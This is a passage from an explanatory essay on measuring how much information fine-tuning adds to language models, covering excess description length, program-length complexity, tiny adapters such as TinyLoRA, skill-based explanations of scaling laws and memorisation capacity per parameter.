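With enough examples the bracket approaches 1, and EDL approaches 1,000 × 13.3 = 13,300 bits, the length of the complete list. After 100 examples, however, EDL is only 62 bits. The model has seen about 95 different codes by then, and encoding the training labels took about 1,265 bits. But it still cannot predict most of the codes, so encoding 100 new labels would take about 1,202 bits, and EDL is the difference between these totals. A low EDL therefore doesn't imply that the model has stored little. If the test questions covered only new products, none of the memorised codes would help. Encoding 100 new labels would then take 1,330 bits, more than the training labels took, and EDL would be about −65 bits.

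EDL per example first rises here and then falls, as in teaching. Donoway and colleagues link the peak to nearly complete coverage and say the growth accelerates until about *K* ln *K* examples, which is 6,900 for the shop. But by their formula, EDL per example peaks much earlier, at 1.79*K*, or 1,790 examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the products.

The test loss is an average, so rare cases barely affect it. A rule that saves 8 bits per question on 1% of the test lowers the average loss by just 0.08 bits. Donoway and colleagues warn that EDL can be low even when the model improves a lot on part of the test. Measuring a narrow skill therefore requires test questions that focus on it.

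A model may also have to learn how to present its answers. Suppose learning the format removes 2 bits of loss over 10 examples and learning the skill removes 5 bits over 1,000, each in a straight line. Between 10 and 1,000 examples, EDL per example is then

10/*n* + 0.0025 × *n* bits.

It falls from 1.03 at 10 examples to 0.32 at 63, then rises to 2.51 at 1,000. An experimenter who stopped at 60 examples would see the falling slope of elicitation while the model still had 94% of the skill to learn. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format separately beforehand. (Their published formula for the earliest phase, when the model is learning both, lacks a factor of one half, but this does not affect the shape of the curve.)

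### How much one label can tell a model

*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often raise a model to a large fraction of its maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues explain this partly by arguing that one label can give a learner many more bits than the label contains, but part of that argument is wrong.

The entropy of a label is its average code length, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and it can never exceed the entropy of either. On average, then, a yes-or-no label gives at most 1 bit of information about the rule behind it, however many candidate rules there are. This contradicts Donoway and colleagues, who write that the mutual information between a label and its rule can be as large as log *m*, for *m* candidate rules,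 even when the label's entropy is small.

A particular label can still be very surprising. In the earlier example with 1,024 candidate rules, a "yes" gave 10 bits because only one rule produced that answer. But a "yes" comes up only once in 1,024 times, and a "no" gives 0.0014 bits, so the question gives 0.011 bits on average. A question that splits the remaining rules evenly gives 1 bit every time, so ten such questions identify the rule.

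Proposition 5.2, the theory paper's formal result, does not close this gap. It assumes that only one rule agrees with the observed label, and that the *m* rules are spread evenly over the *k* possible labels, with *m*/*k* rules predicting each. Together these assumptions require *m*/*k* = 1, so there must be exactly as many rules as labels, and the log *m* bits about the rule equal the log *k* bits in the label. If the labels are "yes" and "no", for example, the learner can consider only two rules.

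A single example can elicit a capability even though that claim is mistaken. In many fine-tuning datasets, each label is a whole text. A worked solution of 200 tokens, at half a bit per token, carries 100 bits. A capable model may also have very few candidates left to choose from. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses. If the model assigns equal probability to these three readings, one example needs only log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to settle which kind of response the user wants. The model needs those bits only once and saves a similar number on every later question, or about 1,580 bits over 1,000 questions.

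A carefully chosen example can be even more informative. Someone who knows the right rule could pick a question for which the answer is "yes" only under that rule, so that the example provides the full 10 bits every time. But the guarantees for EDL assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which isn't true when the training examples are hand-picked. EDL is also noisy for small datasets. Its relative uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so any estimate of what one example can do has to be averaged over many choices of that example.

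### What the experiments found

The numerical results come from the abstract of *Bits That Count* and a short preview in the theory paper. The experiments covered Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a dataset of simple children's stories. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but first rose in teaching. According to the preview, this difference held across models and tasks.

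In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels at random, and EDL fell to nearly zero. Training used about as much compute as it did with the correct labels, so EDL was not simply measuring the amount of training.

Another experiment addresses a possible circularity. If researchers classify a task as elicitation because its EDL is low, the low EDL cannot also confirm that the ability was latent, so they need independent evidence of whether the model had it. The researchers therefore taught a model a related skill first, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured the information that the target task required. The earlier training lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the slope changed from rising, as is typical of teaching, to falling, as in elicitation.

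This is the best evidence for the information view, because the experimenters changed what the model knew and the measure changed as predicted. Briefly training a model on multiplication adds very little to its total training compute, so a forecaster who looked only at compute would have no reason to expect such a change. However, the model got the information from that earlier training, which EDL on the target task does not count.

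The preview gives rounded ranges without error bars or the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how much the factor of 10 to 100 varies between models and tasks. The intervention shows that prior knowledge lowers EDL, but not that every low EDL comes from prior knowledge. Each measurement also requires an existing model and labelled examples, so a forecast for a future model would take a further step.

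The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, because in reinforcement learning there may be no correct answer for Alice to send. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) compared the two methods on three-digit addition. At the same accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In another test, some of the training answers contained planted two-digit secrets. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret bits and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely produced the secrets in its own attempts and so received no reward for them. An update can therefore store many details that don't contribute to the skill, and the amount depends on the training method.

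### How much an adapter can hold

*Bits That Count* also uses EDL, divided by the number of trainable parameters, to predict when training a small adapter will give worse results than training the whole model. Adapters fell behind at about 1 bit per parameter or more in teaching, but at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation.

The amount that fine-tuning can teach a model seems to be limited by how much its trainable parameters can store. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters to memorise random tokens, and the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Training the whole model stored 3.95 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Generalisable information could plausibly take up somewhat more room, since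 a skill has to work on inputs the model has not seen.

Storage cannot explain the much lower limit for elicitation, because an adapter that can memorise 2 bits per parameter is far from full at 0.1. Another possible explanation is that the adapter has to reach the right places in the network, however many bits it carries. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly describes each trained parameter as helping the model access knowledge it already has. The parameters' placement does affect storage. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters of about 400,000 parameters stored 2.27 bits per parameter in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but only 0.53 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Donoway and colleagues say that the limits' theoretical basis and precise values are open questions.

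Taken at face value, the two limits imply that the slow learner needs at most ten times as many adapter parameters as the fast learner, even though it learns a hundred times as many bits. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, the fast learner needs 350 to 3,500 parameters for its 35 bits. At 1 bit per parameter, the slow learner needs 3,500 parameters for its 3,500 bits. In practice, neither limit matters for a task this small, because even the smallest standard LoRA adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million parameters, enough for at least 11,500 bits in elicitation and over a million in teaching.

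## Other counts of the information needed: program length and trainable parameters

EDL describes a supervised fine-tuning run, so it does not apply to prompts or to adapters trained by reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure the length of the computer program that adapts the model, which covers every method of adaptation. They developed this measure to settle a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training only teaches it which formats to use with people.

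Supporters cited evidence that a thousand examples can teach a base model to follow instructions well, that an adapter with under 1% of the model's parameters can fit it to a new task, and that a carefully written prompt is sometimes enough. Critics answered that on many tasks a few examples are not enough to reach the maximum score. The argument was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" precisely, and because examples, parameters and prompts lacked the common unit that program length provides.

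### The shortest program for a task

A task *T* consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. For school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score *d* is

*C*(*T* at *d*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least *d*.

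This program must contain everything it uses. A program that solves 90% of word problems without a language model would have to include a good deal of English as well as arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. If the program may also read a model's weights *θ* at no cost, the shortest length is the conditional complexity, *C*(*T* at *d*, given *θ*). Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that the model holds about the task as the difference:

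*I* = *C*(*T* at *d*) − *C*(*T* at *d*, given *θ*).

The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many tasks of practical interest and a high *d*, the first term is large and the second is small.

*I* is never negative, because a program can always ignore the weights. It also cannot exceed the length of the weights by more than a small constant, because a program without access to them could contain a copy. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at 16 bits per parameter, this limit is 512 billion bits. Nobody knows how to measure *I* closely, since that would require finding the shortest program that does school maths without a language model. Even for the conditional complexity, we can find only upper bounds in practice, because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

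The length also depends on the programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take Python and all its libraries as given, so a program can use a large software library and only the line that imports it adds to the length. Switching to another language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could be larger than the few thousand bits in the shortest programs here. Running time isn't counted, so a program may retrain the model every time it starts.

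### Prompts, training data and adapters

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote three types of program:

- **Compressed prompts.** The program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. It decompresses them with the model's own probabilities and puts them in front of each question.
- **Compressed training data.** The program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. This is Alice's message to Bob stored in a file, except that the file must also contain the questions, which Bob already had.
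- **Stored adapters.** The program contains the trained numbers of an adapter, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model.

For each model and task, the comparison includes only the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. Prompts mostly did best at the shortest lengths, compressed data in the middle and adapters at the longest. The number of bits each method needs explains most of this order. A prompt with two examples can take a few hundred bits, and compressed training data gets longer with every example. An adapter has the same length whether it was trained on a hundred examples or all 395,000 in the maths training set, and even a small adapter is long. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each, and a model has hundreds of such matrices.

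In the shortest programs, most of the length is Python code. The script for the prompt method takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program that took Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K uses this method, its prompt takes 654 bits. The script's length is its number of characters, so shortening the variable names would reduce it. Differences of a few hundred bits between such programs therefore mean little.

### What programs of different lengths achieved

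The table gives some of the results for models at the end of their first training stage. SmolLM3 is an open model with 3 billion parameters. FLORES is a set of translations, here from English to French. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation. IFEval tests whether a model follows rules such as "use only lowercase".

| Model | Task | Score | Program length (bits) |
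| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | FLORES | 34.43 BLEU (22.63 unmodified) | 3,992 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | GSM8K | 67.6% (its best) | 5 million |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | IFEval | 68.5% (its best) | 25 million |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | GSM8K | 58.4% (its best) | 50 billion |

The last few points require by far the most information. The larger Olmo 3 needed about 275 times as many bits to score 78.4% as to score 72.2%, and even longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Whether the adaptation counts as superficial therefore depends on the target score, and both sides of the dispute were partly right. A very short program can produce most of the improvement, as the supporters claimed, but the maximum score may need a great deal of information, as the critics found.

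Another objection came from Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show when only its output layer is retrained. Reasoning tasks did not meet that definition. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the output layer of the smaller Olmo 3, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, and other methods did better at the same length. The failure on reasoning tasks therefore reflects a weakness of the method, not evidence that the tasks need much information.

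Some of the upper bounds are very loose. The bound for SmolLM3, 50 billion bits, is the length of all its fine-tuned weights. But the training set that produced those weights compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that contained this data and repeated the fine-tuning exactly would produce the same weights and the same score, so the bound is more than a thousand times too high. It is harder to judge how loose the bounds are at the short end of the curve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried without success to shorten programs further by combining a little training data with a few trained parameters. They could not tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the idea was a poor one.

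### Before and after post-training

The same measure can track how the information needed changes during training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared three versions of SmolLM3 and of the smaller Olmo 3: with random weights, after the first training stage and after post-training. With random weights, the best Olmo 3 score was close to zero on GSM8K but 26.6% on IFEval, probably because even gibberish satisfies a rule like "do not use commas".

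Pre-training made good scores possible, but only with long programs. With 100,000 bits, scores were still far below the maximum. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores, whereas the pre-trained Olmo 3 had needed 5 million bits for its best GSM8K score. Post-training also raised the maximum scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

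Post-training put information into the weights that a long program would otherwise have had to contain, without reducing the total amount the task requires. The developers of Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens to post-train its models, including training data for both benchmarks, which may explain part of the drop in program length. A count of bits therefore applies to only one checkpoint, and the counts for two checkpoints of the same model can differ by a factor of several hundred. Total training compute hardly reflects this difference, because most of it was used before post-training.

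### Training a few random parameters

A simpler way to limit the information in an adaptation is to limit how many parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap.

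At 16 bits per parameter, 10 to 100 parameters hold 160 to 1,600 bits, and 10,000 hold 160,000. Choosing the parameters at random keeps the description short, because anyone with the same random seed can work out which ones they are. If an experimenter instead searched a model of 7 billion parameters for the best 100, specifying the position of each one would take about 33 bits, about twice the 16 bits needed for its value.

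A logistic curve, the S-shape that also links loss to accuracy, fits the relation between the number of parameters and the share recovered. Suppose the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters *k*, and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. It is then

share recovered = 1 / (1 + (100/*k*)^0.64).

This gives 19% for 10 parameters, 81% for 1,000 and 99% for 100,000. The first hundred parameters recover half of the gap, but as with program length, the last few percent require the most, with another 90,000 parameters needed to go from 95% to 99%. The parameter counts are again upper bounds.

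An experiment on a much smaller model gives similar results. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes adapting bert-tiny, a pre-trained model of 4.4 million parameters, to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The experimenters froze the part that stores the vocabulary and adjusted the other 413,314 parameters only through fixed random combinations of a short list of trained numbers. Training started to work quite abruptly when the list reached about 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, around half a percent of the number of adjusted parameters. Two small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32% of their parameter counts. Those networks were also of a different type, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, and the experimenters warn against extending a result from one small model and one task to large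 models.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Training only a few parameters one by one leaves most of a network unchanged. TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, lets each trained number affect many weights at once. Ordinary LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W′* = *W* + *AB*,

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices of trained numbers. Their size depends on the width of the model, so even the smallest LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters, or 48 million bits. TinyLoRA uses

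*W′* = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ.

Only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ are trained. The other parts work as follows:

1. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which *W* acts most strongly. *V* holds these directions for the matrix's input, *U* holds them for its output, and Σ holds their strengths. Morris and colleagues keep the two strongest.
2. The *P* matrices are small, random and fixed. Multiplying each by its *v* and adding them up gives a 2 × 2 matrix, which remixes the two directions.
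3. Several weight matrices can share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 196 of these matrices. If 16 of them share each number, 13 numbers cover the whole model.

Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters on GSM8K with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. At 16 bits each, the parameters take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The model was the version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had already post-trained to follow instructions.

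| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter raised the score by about 4 points. The starting score is somewhat uncertain, since the same model scored 88.2% before this training in another evaluation that Morris and colleagues quote. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters.

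The information needed also depends on the starting model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' models needed only very short programs after post-training, and Morris and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been post-trained. The 208 bits were therefore enough for a last improvement to a finished model, but turning a base model into one that scores 91% could take many more. Morris and colleagues also estimate that Llama 3 models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models for the same performance, and they caution that all their tests were in maths.

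### Why reinforcement learning needed so few numbers

Morris and colleagues start their explanation with what each method gives the model to learn. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to predict every token of a worked solution. Some tokens carry the reasoning and others reflect the writer's choice of words, but the data doesn't mark which are which, so the adapter has to fit both. In reinforcement learning, the only new information is whether each of the model's own attempts succeeded. Features unrelated to success average out over many attempts.

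GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, and Morris and colleagues used four attempts per problem in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts in total. Each attempt is graded only pass or fail, so the rewards supply at most 90,000 bits. If a worked solution carries 100 bits, as in the earlier example of 200 tokens at half a bit each, the 7,500 solutions carry 750,000 bits, much of it about wording. The adapter can hold only 208 bits, so most of the rewards must have been redundant or irrelevant to what it stored.

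This is still a hypothesis. Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted secrets supports it, but Morris and colleagues' comparison changed more than the training method, because its supervised runs used solutions the model had not written. Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. A supervised run on the model's own correct solutions would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar wording.

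They also suggest how 13 numbers could be enough. The model may already have the knowledge to solve the problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers, which is known to help in maths. In their runs on a harder set of problems, models whose adapters had more parameters tended to write longer answers and earn higher rewards. This fits the theory but does not show that the longer answers caused the higher rewards.

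### Why the counts disagree

The 4,358 bits for Olmo 3 are about twenty times the 208 bits for TinyLoRA, partly because only the Olmo 3 figure includes the code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' scripts take between 2,000 and 8,400 bits, so a complete TinyLoRA program would probably also take several thousand.

| Measure | What it counts | Unit | What costs nothing | Upper bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
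| EDL | Reusable information from the answers in one fine-tuning run | Bits | Questions, code, training procedure | No. It is an estimate for that run, and another training method can give more or less |
| Task complexity | The whole program added to the weights | Bits | Weights, Python libraries, running time, the search for the program | Yes, on the shortest program |
| Trained parameters | Numbers changed to recover a given share of the gap | Parameters | Precision of each number, code, training data | Yes, on the fewest parameters |
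| Adapter size | Storage for the trained numbers | Bits or bytes | Code, random matrices, training data | Yes, on what the adapter can hold, but not on the shortest program |

An adapter's size measures how much information it can hold, but it may use little of that capacity, as the low limits for elicitation in *Bits That Count* suggest. Donoway and colleagues point out that a 32-bit parameter could in theory hold 32 bits of information but rarely holds nearly that much.

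EDL and program length can rank the same tasks in opposite orders because they leave out different things. Suppose a model learns to classify long documents from 10 examples, with its loss falling in a straight line from 8 bits per answer to 1. Another task has very short questions but takes 100 examples for the same fall. EDL is 35 bits for the documents and 350 for the short questions, so the documents look ten times easier. Now suppose each document takes 1,000 bits to encode and each short question takes 20. The answers take 4.5 bits each on average, so a program containing the training data needs 10 × 1,004.5 = 10,045 bits for the documents and 100 × 24.5 = 2,450 bits for the short questions, plus the same script for both. By program length, the documents are about four times harder, unless someone finds a shorter kind of program. Unpredictable wording has a similar effect because it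 adds to program length but is subtracted from EDL.

The order can also change within a single measure when the target score changes. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard maths problems and tested it on several benchmarks. With 13 trained parameters, it achieved 74% of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but only 11% on Minerva Math. With 196, it achieved 88% of the gain on both. MATH500 therefore appears to need far fewer bits if the target is half of the gain, but if the target is 85%, 196 parameters are enough for both.

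## The view that information explains the compute laws

On the reconciling view, compute laws and bit counts describe the same process. A larger model that processes more text can learn more of the patterns that help predict text. Processing text takes compute, so the loss falls as compute rises, but it falls because of what the model has learned. The bits that someone must add after pre-training are those the model did not learn during it.

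A theory of this kind should explain why the loss falls as a power law. Ideally it should also predict something that the fitted formulas don't.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

The simplest version is the quantization model. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, make three assumptions:

- Prediction depends on separate units, or quanta, such as a fact or a procedure. A model has either learned a unit or not.
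- Some of these skills reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which text uses the skills follow a power law. A randomly chosen token uses the skill of rank *k* with probability *p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1)/*Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The scaling laws then follow in four steps:

1. Suppose that knowing a skill saves *s* bits each time the text uses it. After *n* skills, the excess loss is *s* times the total frequency of the skills still missing, which is roughly *s* × *n*^−α/(α*Z*).
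2. A model needs τ examples to learn a skill. In *D* tokens, skill *k* occurs about *D* × *p*ₖ times, so the last skill learned is the one with *D* × *p*ₙ = τ. The number of skills therefore grows as *D*^(1/(α+1)).
3. Substituting this into step 1, the excess loss falls as *D*^−(α/(α+1)).
4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with *N* parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to *N*, and the excess loss falls as *N*^−α.

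The table follows three skills for α = 1/3, with τ = 1,000 examples and *s* = 5 bits.

| Rank of the skill | How often text uses it | Tokens needed to learn it | Excess loss at that point (bits per token) | Part of the fall due to this skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Once in 36,000 tokens | 36 million | 0.42 | 0.00014 |
| 8,000 | Once in 576,000 tokens | 576 million | 0.21 | 0.0000087 |
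| 64,000 | Once in 9.2 million tokens | 9.2 billion | 0.10 | 0.00000054 |

From one row to the next, the model needs 16 times as much text and the excess loss halves, which is a power law with exponent 1/4. Yet a test of the rarest skill alone would show no progress at 9 billion tokens and success soon afterwards, while the average loss fell by about half a millionth of a bit. (Researchers dispute how often real benchmark scores jump like this.)

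In this theory, compute matters only because processing each token takes operations. If a developer adds text that makes the rarest skill 16 times as common, the same model learns it after 576 million tokens, with a sixteenth of the compute. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict a future capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Forecasters would also need τ, which the theory does not specify.

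### How well the skill model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data that met their assumptions. They trained networks on a mix of 500 puzzles. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the networks and training sets grew, the average loss fell roughly as predicted, although the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law if the data have the right structure, but it doesn't show that ordinary text has that structure.

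The test on real language models was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models, which implies that skill frequencies should fall with rank as a power of −1.083. To find the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, which they considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. The result is compatible with the theory, but also with a wide range of other exponents. Chinchilla's refitted parameter exponent of 0.348, which describes how loss falls towards a floor above zero, would imply a slope of −1.35, also within 0.2 of the measured slope.

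Individual tokens did not clearly support the theory either. For some, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the tokens that improved at several sizes as depending on many skills. They acknowledge that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per model size.

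The model also predicts how the exponents for data and parameters relate. With a parameter exponent of 0.348, the data exponent should be 0.348/1.348 = 0.258, but it is 0.366 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Halving the data term should therefore take about 15 times as much text, but under the fitted formula it takes less than 7 times as much. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts parameter exponents well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which the time to learn *n* skills is proportional to *n* under some common training methods. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results.

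Zhao and Ren generalise the data law by separating how often a skill occurs from how much it contributes in total to the loss. If frequency falls with rank as *r*^−ζ and total contribution falls as *r*^−β, the data exponent is (β − 1)/ζ. The quantization model is the case where both ζ and β equal α + 1. If rarer skills instead save more bits per use, with the saving growing as *r*^0.1, then for α = 1/3, β is 1.23 and the data exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.175.

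This extra freedom doesn't remove the mismatch with Chinchilla. Zhao and Ren require ζ to be greater than 1, so if each skill still takes the same number of parameters, the data exponent must be smaller than the parameter exponent, β − 1. Their technical note derives its theoretical curves analytically and takes its empirical ones from earlier work, so it adds an explanation but no new test. It also implies that if the number of skills is finite, the power law must eventually end and the excess loss then falls exponentially, which could be tested, at least in principle.

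### Why parameters and data grow together

Hoffmann and colleagues found by experiment that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. The quantization model implies that tokens should grow slightly faster, because learning *n* skills takes parameters proportional to *n* but tokens proportional to *n*^(α+1). For α = 1/3, ten times the compute should go into 2.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the tokens.

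Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, derive the equal split from a limit on prediction error. They suppose that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer generates the data, and that the learner can only use a finite network. The learner's average excess loss over *T* examples is then at most

(information in the finite network) / *T* + (error that the finite network cannot avoid).

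The numerator is the amount of information about the data source that the learner needs to settle on its finite network. If that is 1,000 nats, the first term is 0.1 nats after 10,000 examples and 0.01 after 100,000. A wider network requires slightly more information but can approximate the source more closely. In Jeon and Van Roy's example, ignoring logarithmic factors, the first term falls as 1/*T* and the second as one over the number of parameters. Compute is proportional to *T* times the number of parameters, so the sum of the two terms is smallest when *T* and the number of parameters both grow as the square root of compute.

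The bound matches the observed split of compute between parameters and data, but it overestimates how fast loss falls. It implies that a hundredfold rise in compute should cut the excess loss about tenfold, again apart from logarithmic factors, while the refitted Chinchilla formula implies only a 2.3-fold cut. This mismatch is no surprise, because the bound assumes data generated by a network with one hidden layer, but real text is not produced that way. The agreement on the split is weak evidence, because any formula whose two terms fall at the same rate implies that parameters and data should grow equally. Jeon and Van Roy also assume that the learner draws perfect conclusions from its data, which leaves out the difficulty of training.

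*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes a chain reaction in which learning one concept lets the model learn another. Suppose one text involves only addition, a second involves addition and carrying, and a third involves carrying and long multiplication. The model learns addition from the first text. Carrying is then the only unknown concept in the second, so the model can learn it, and then long multiplication from the third. Without the first text, it would learn none of the three concepts.

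Engineers use the same procedure to restore missing symbols in a message protected by a low-density parity-check code. They solve each check equation that has only one missing symbol, which may leave another equation with only one missing. The process stalls if there are too few equations for the number of missing symbols. Nayak and Varshney assume that the number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its parameters. Learning stalls if there are too few texts per concept, and the developer wastes compute on redundant text if there are too many. They therefore prove that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Like Jeon and Van Roy, they explain a rule that others had already measured.

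The theory also covers abilities that combine several skills. Two skills are linked if their concepts occur together in enough texts, and the model can combine any skills connected by a path of links. In the simplest kind of random network, almost all skills are in small separate clusters when the average skill has less than one link. At an average of 1.5 links, the largest cluster contains 58% of the skills, and at 3 it contains 94%. A steady increase in training text can therefore produce a fairly sudden ability to combine skills. Advanced skills connect later because they need more shared texts and have prerequisites. A task that draws on several levels of skill would improve in steps, with plateaus in between.

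If the theory is right, a flat benchmark score doesn't show that progress has ended. But using the theory to predict when the score will next rise requires counting the concepts in real text and the links between them, without relying on the scores the theory is meant to predict.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Both skill theories assume that a model's capacity grows in proportion to its parameters. Experiments on storage support this directly. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, so they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work determined by the employer. These attributes and a randomly chosen pronoun take about 48 bits per person. For a million people, recording which names occur adds about 9 bits per person. A million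 biographies therefore contain roughly 57 million bits of facts, however many sentences describe them.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Across many model sizes and shapes, this minimum levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, so storing the million biographies requires a model with about 28 million parameters. Reaching that level required about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training. With 100 exposures, the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

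In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues used strings of random tokens instead. They measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the training strings with the trained model than without it, and added data until this difference stopped growing. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only about a third of a bit per parameter.

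Several differences probably explain why this estimate is higher than 2 bits. Morris and colleagues counted every bit the model saved on exact training strings, including partial knowledge of a token. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated a lower bound and counted only the facts, though their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. Those models stored the facts in a form that could be used to answer new questions, which may take more space than storing a string to recite. No experiment here isolated any of these factors, so their relative importance is unclear.

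Given these limits, large models cannot mainly be storing their training text. A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter allows 0.18 bits per token at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and about 0.02 at the ratio for the larger Olmo 3. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, memorisation decreased and the models began to learn patterns that also helped with new text.

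The biographies also provide some of the best evidence that compute is a poor substitute for information. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, but still showed the models each useful fact 100 times. Processing eight times as many tokens took about eight times the compute for a given model, yet capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. When the models saw each useful fact 1,000 times, the loss was only a factor of 1.3, even without the token.

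### Information for a learner with limited compute

So far, compute has only served to extract information that the text already contained. But how much information a text contains also depends on how much compute the reader has. A short program can expand a 256-bit key into a billion bits that look random. Someone with unlimited compute could try every key, so for them the sequence contains little more information than the key and the program. A learner with realistic compute can't find the key or predict the next bit, so the sequence is noise to that learner.

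*From Entropy to Epiplexity* turns this into a definition. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset within a given amount of computing time. Choose the one that minimises

(length of the program) + (expected code length of the data under the program).

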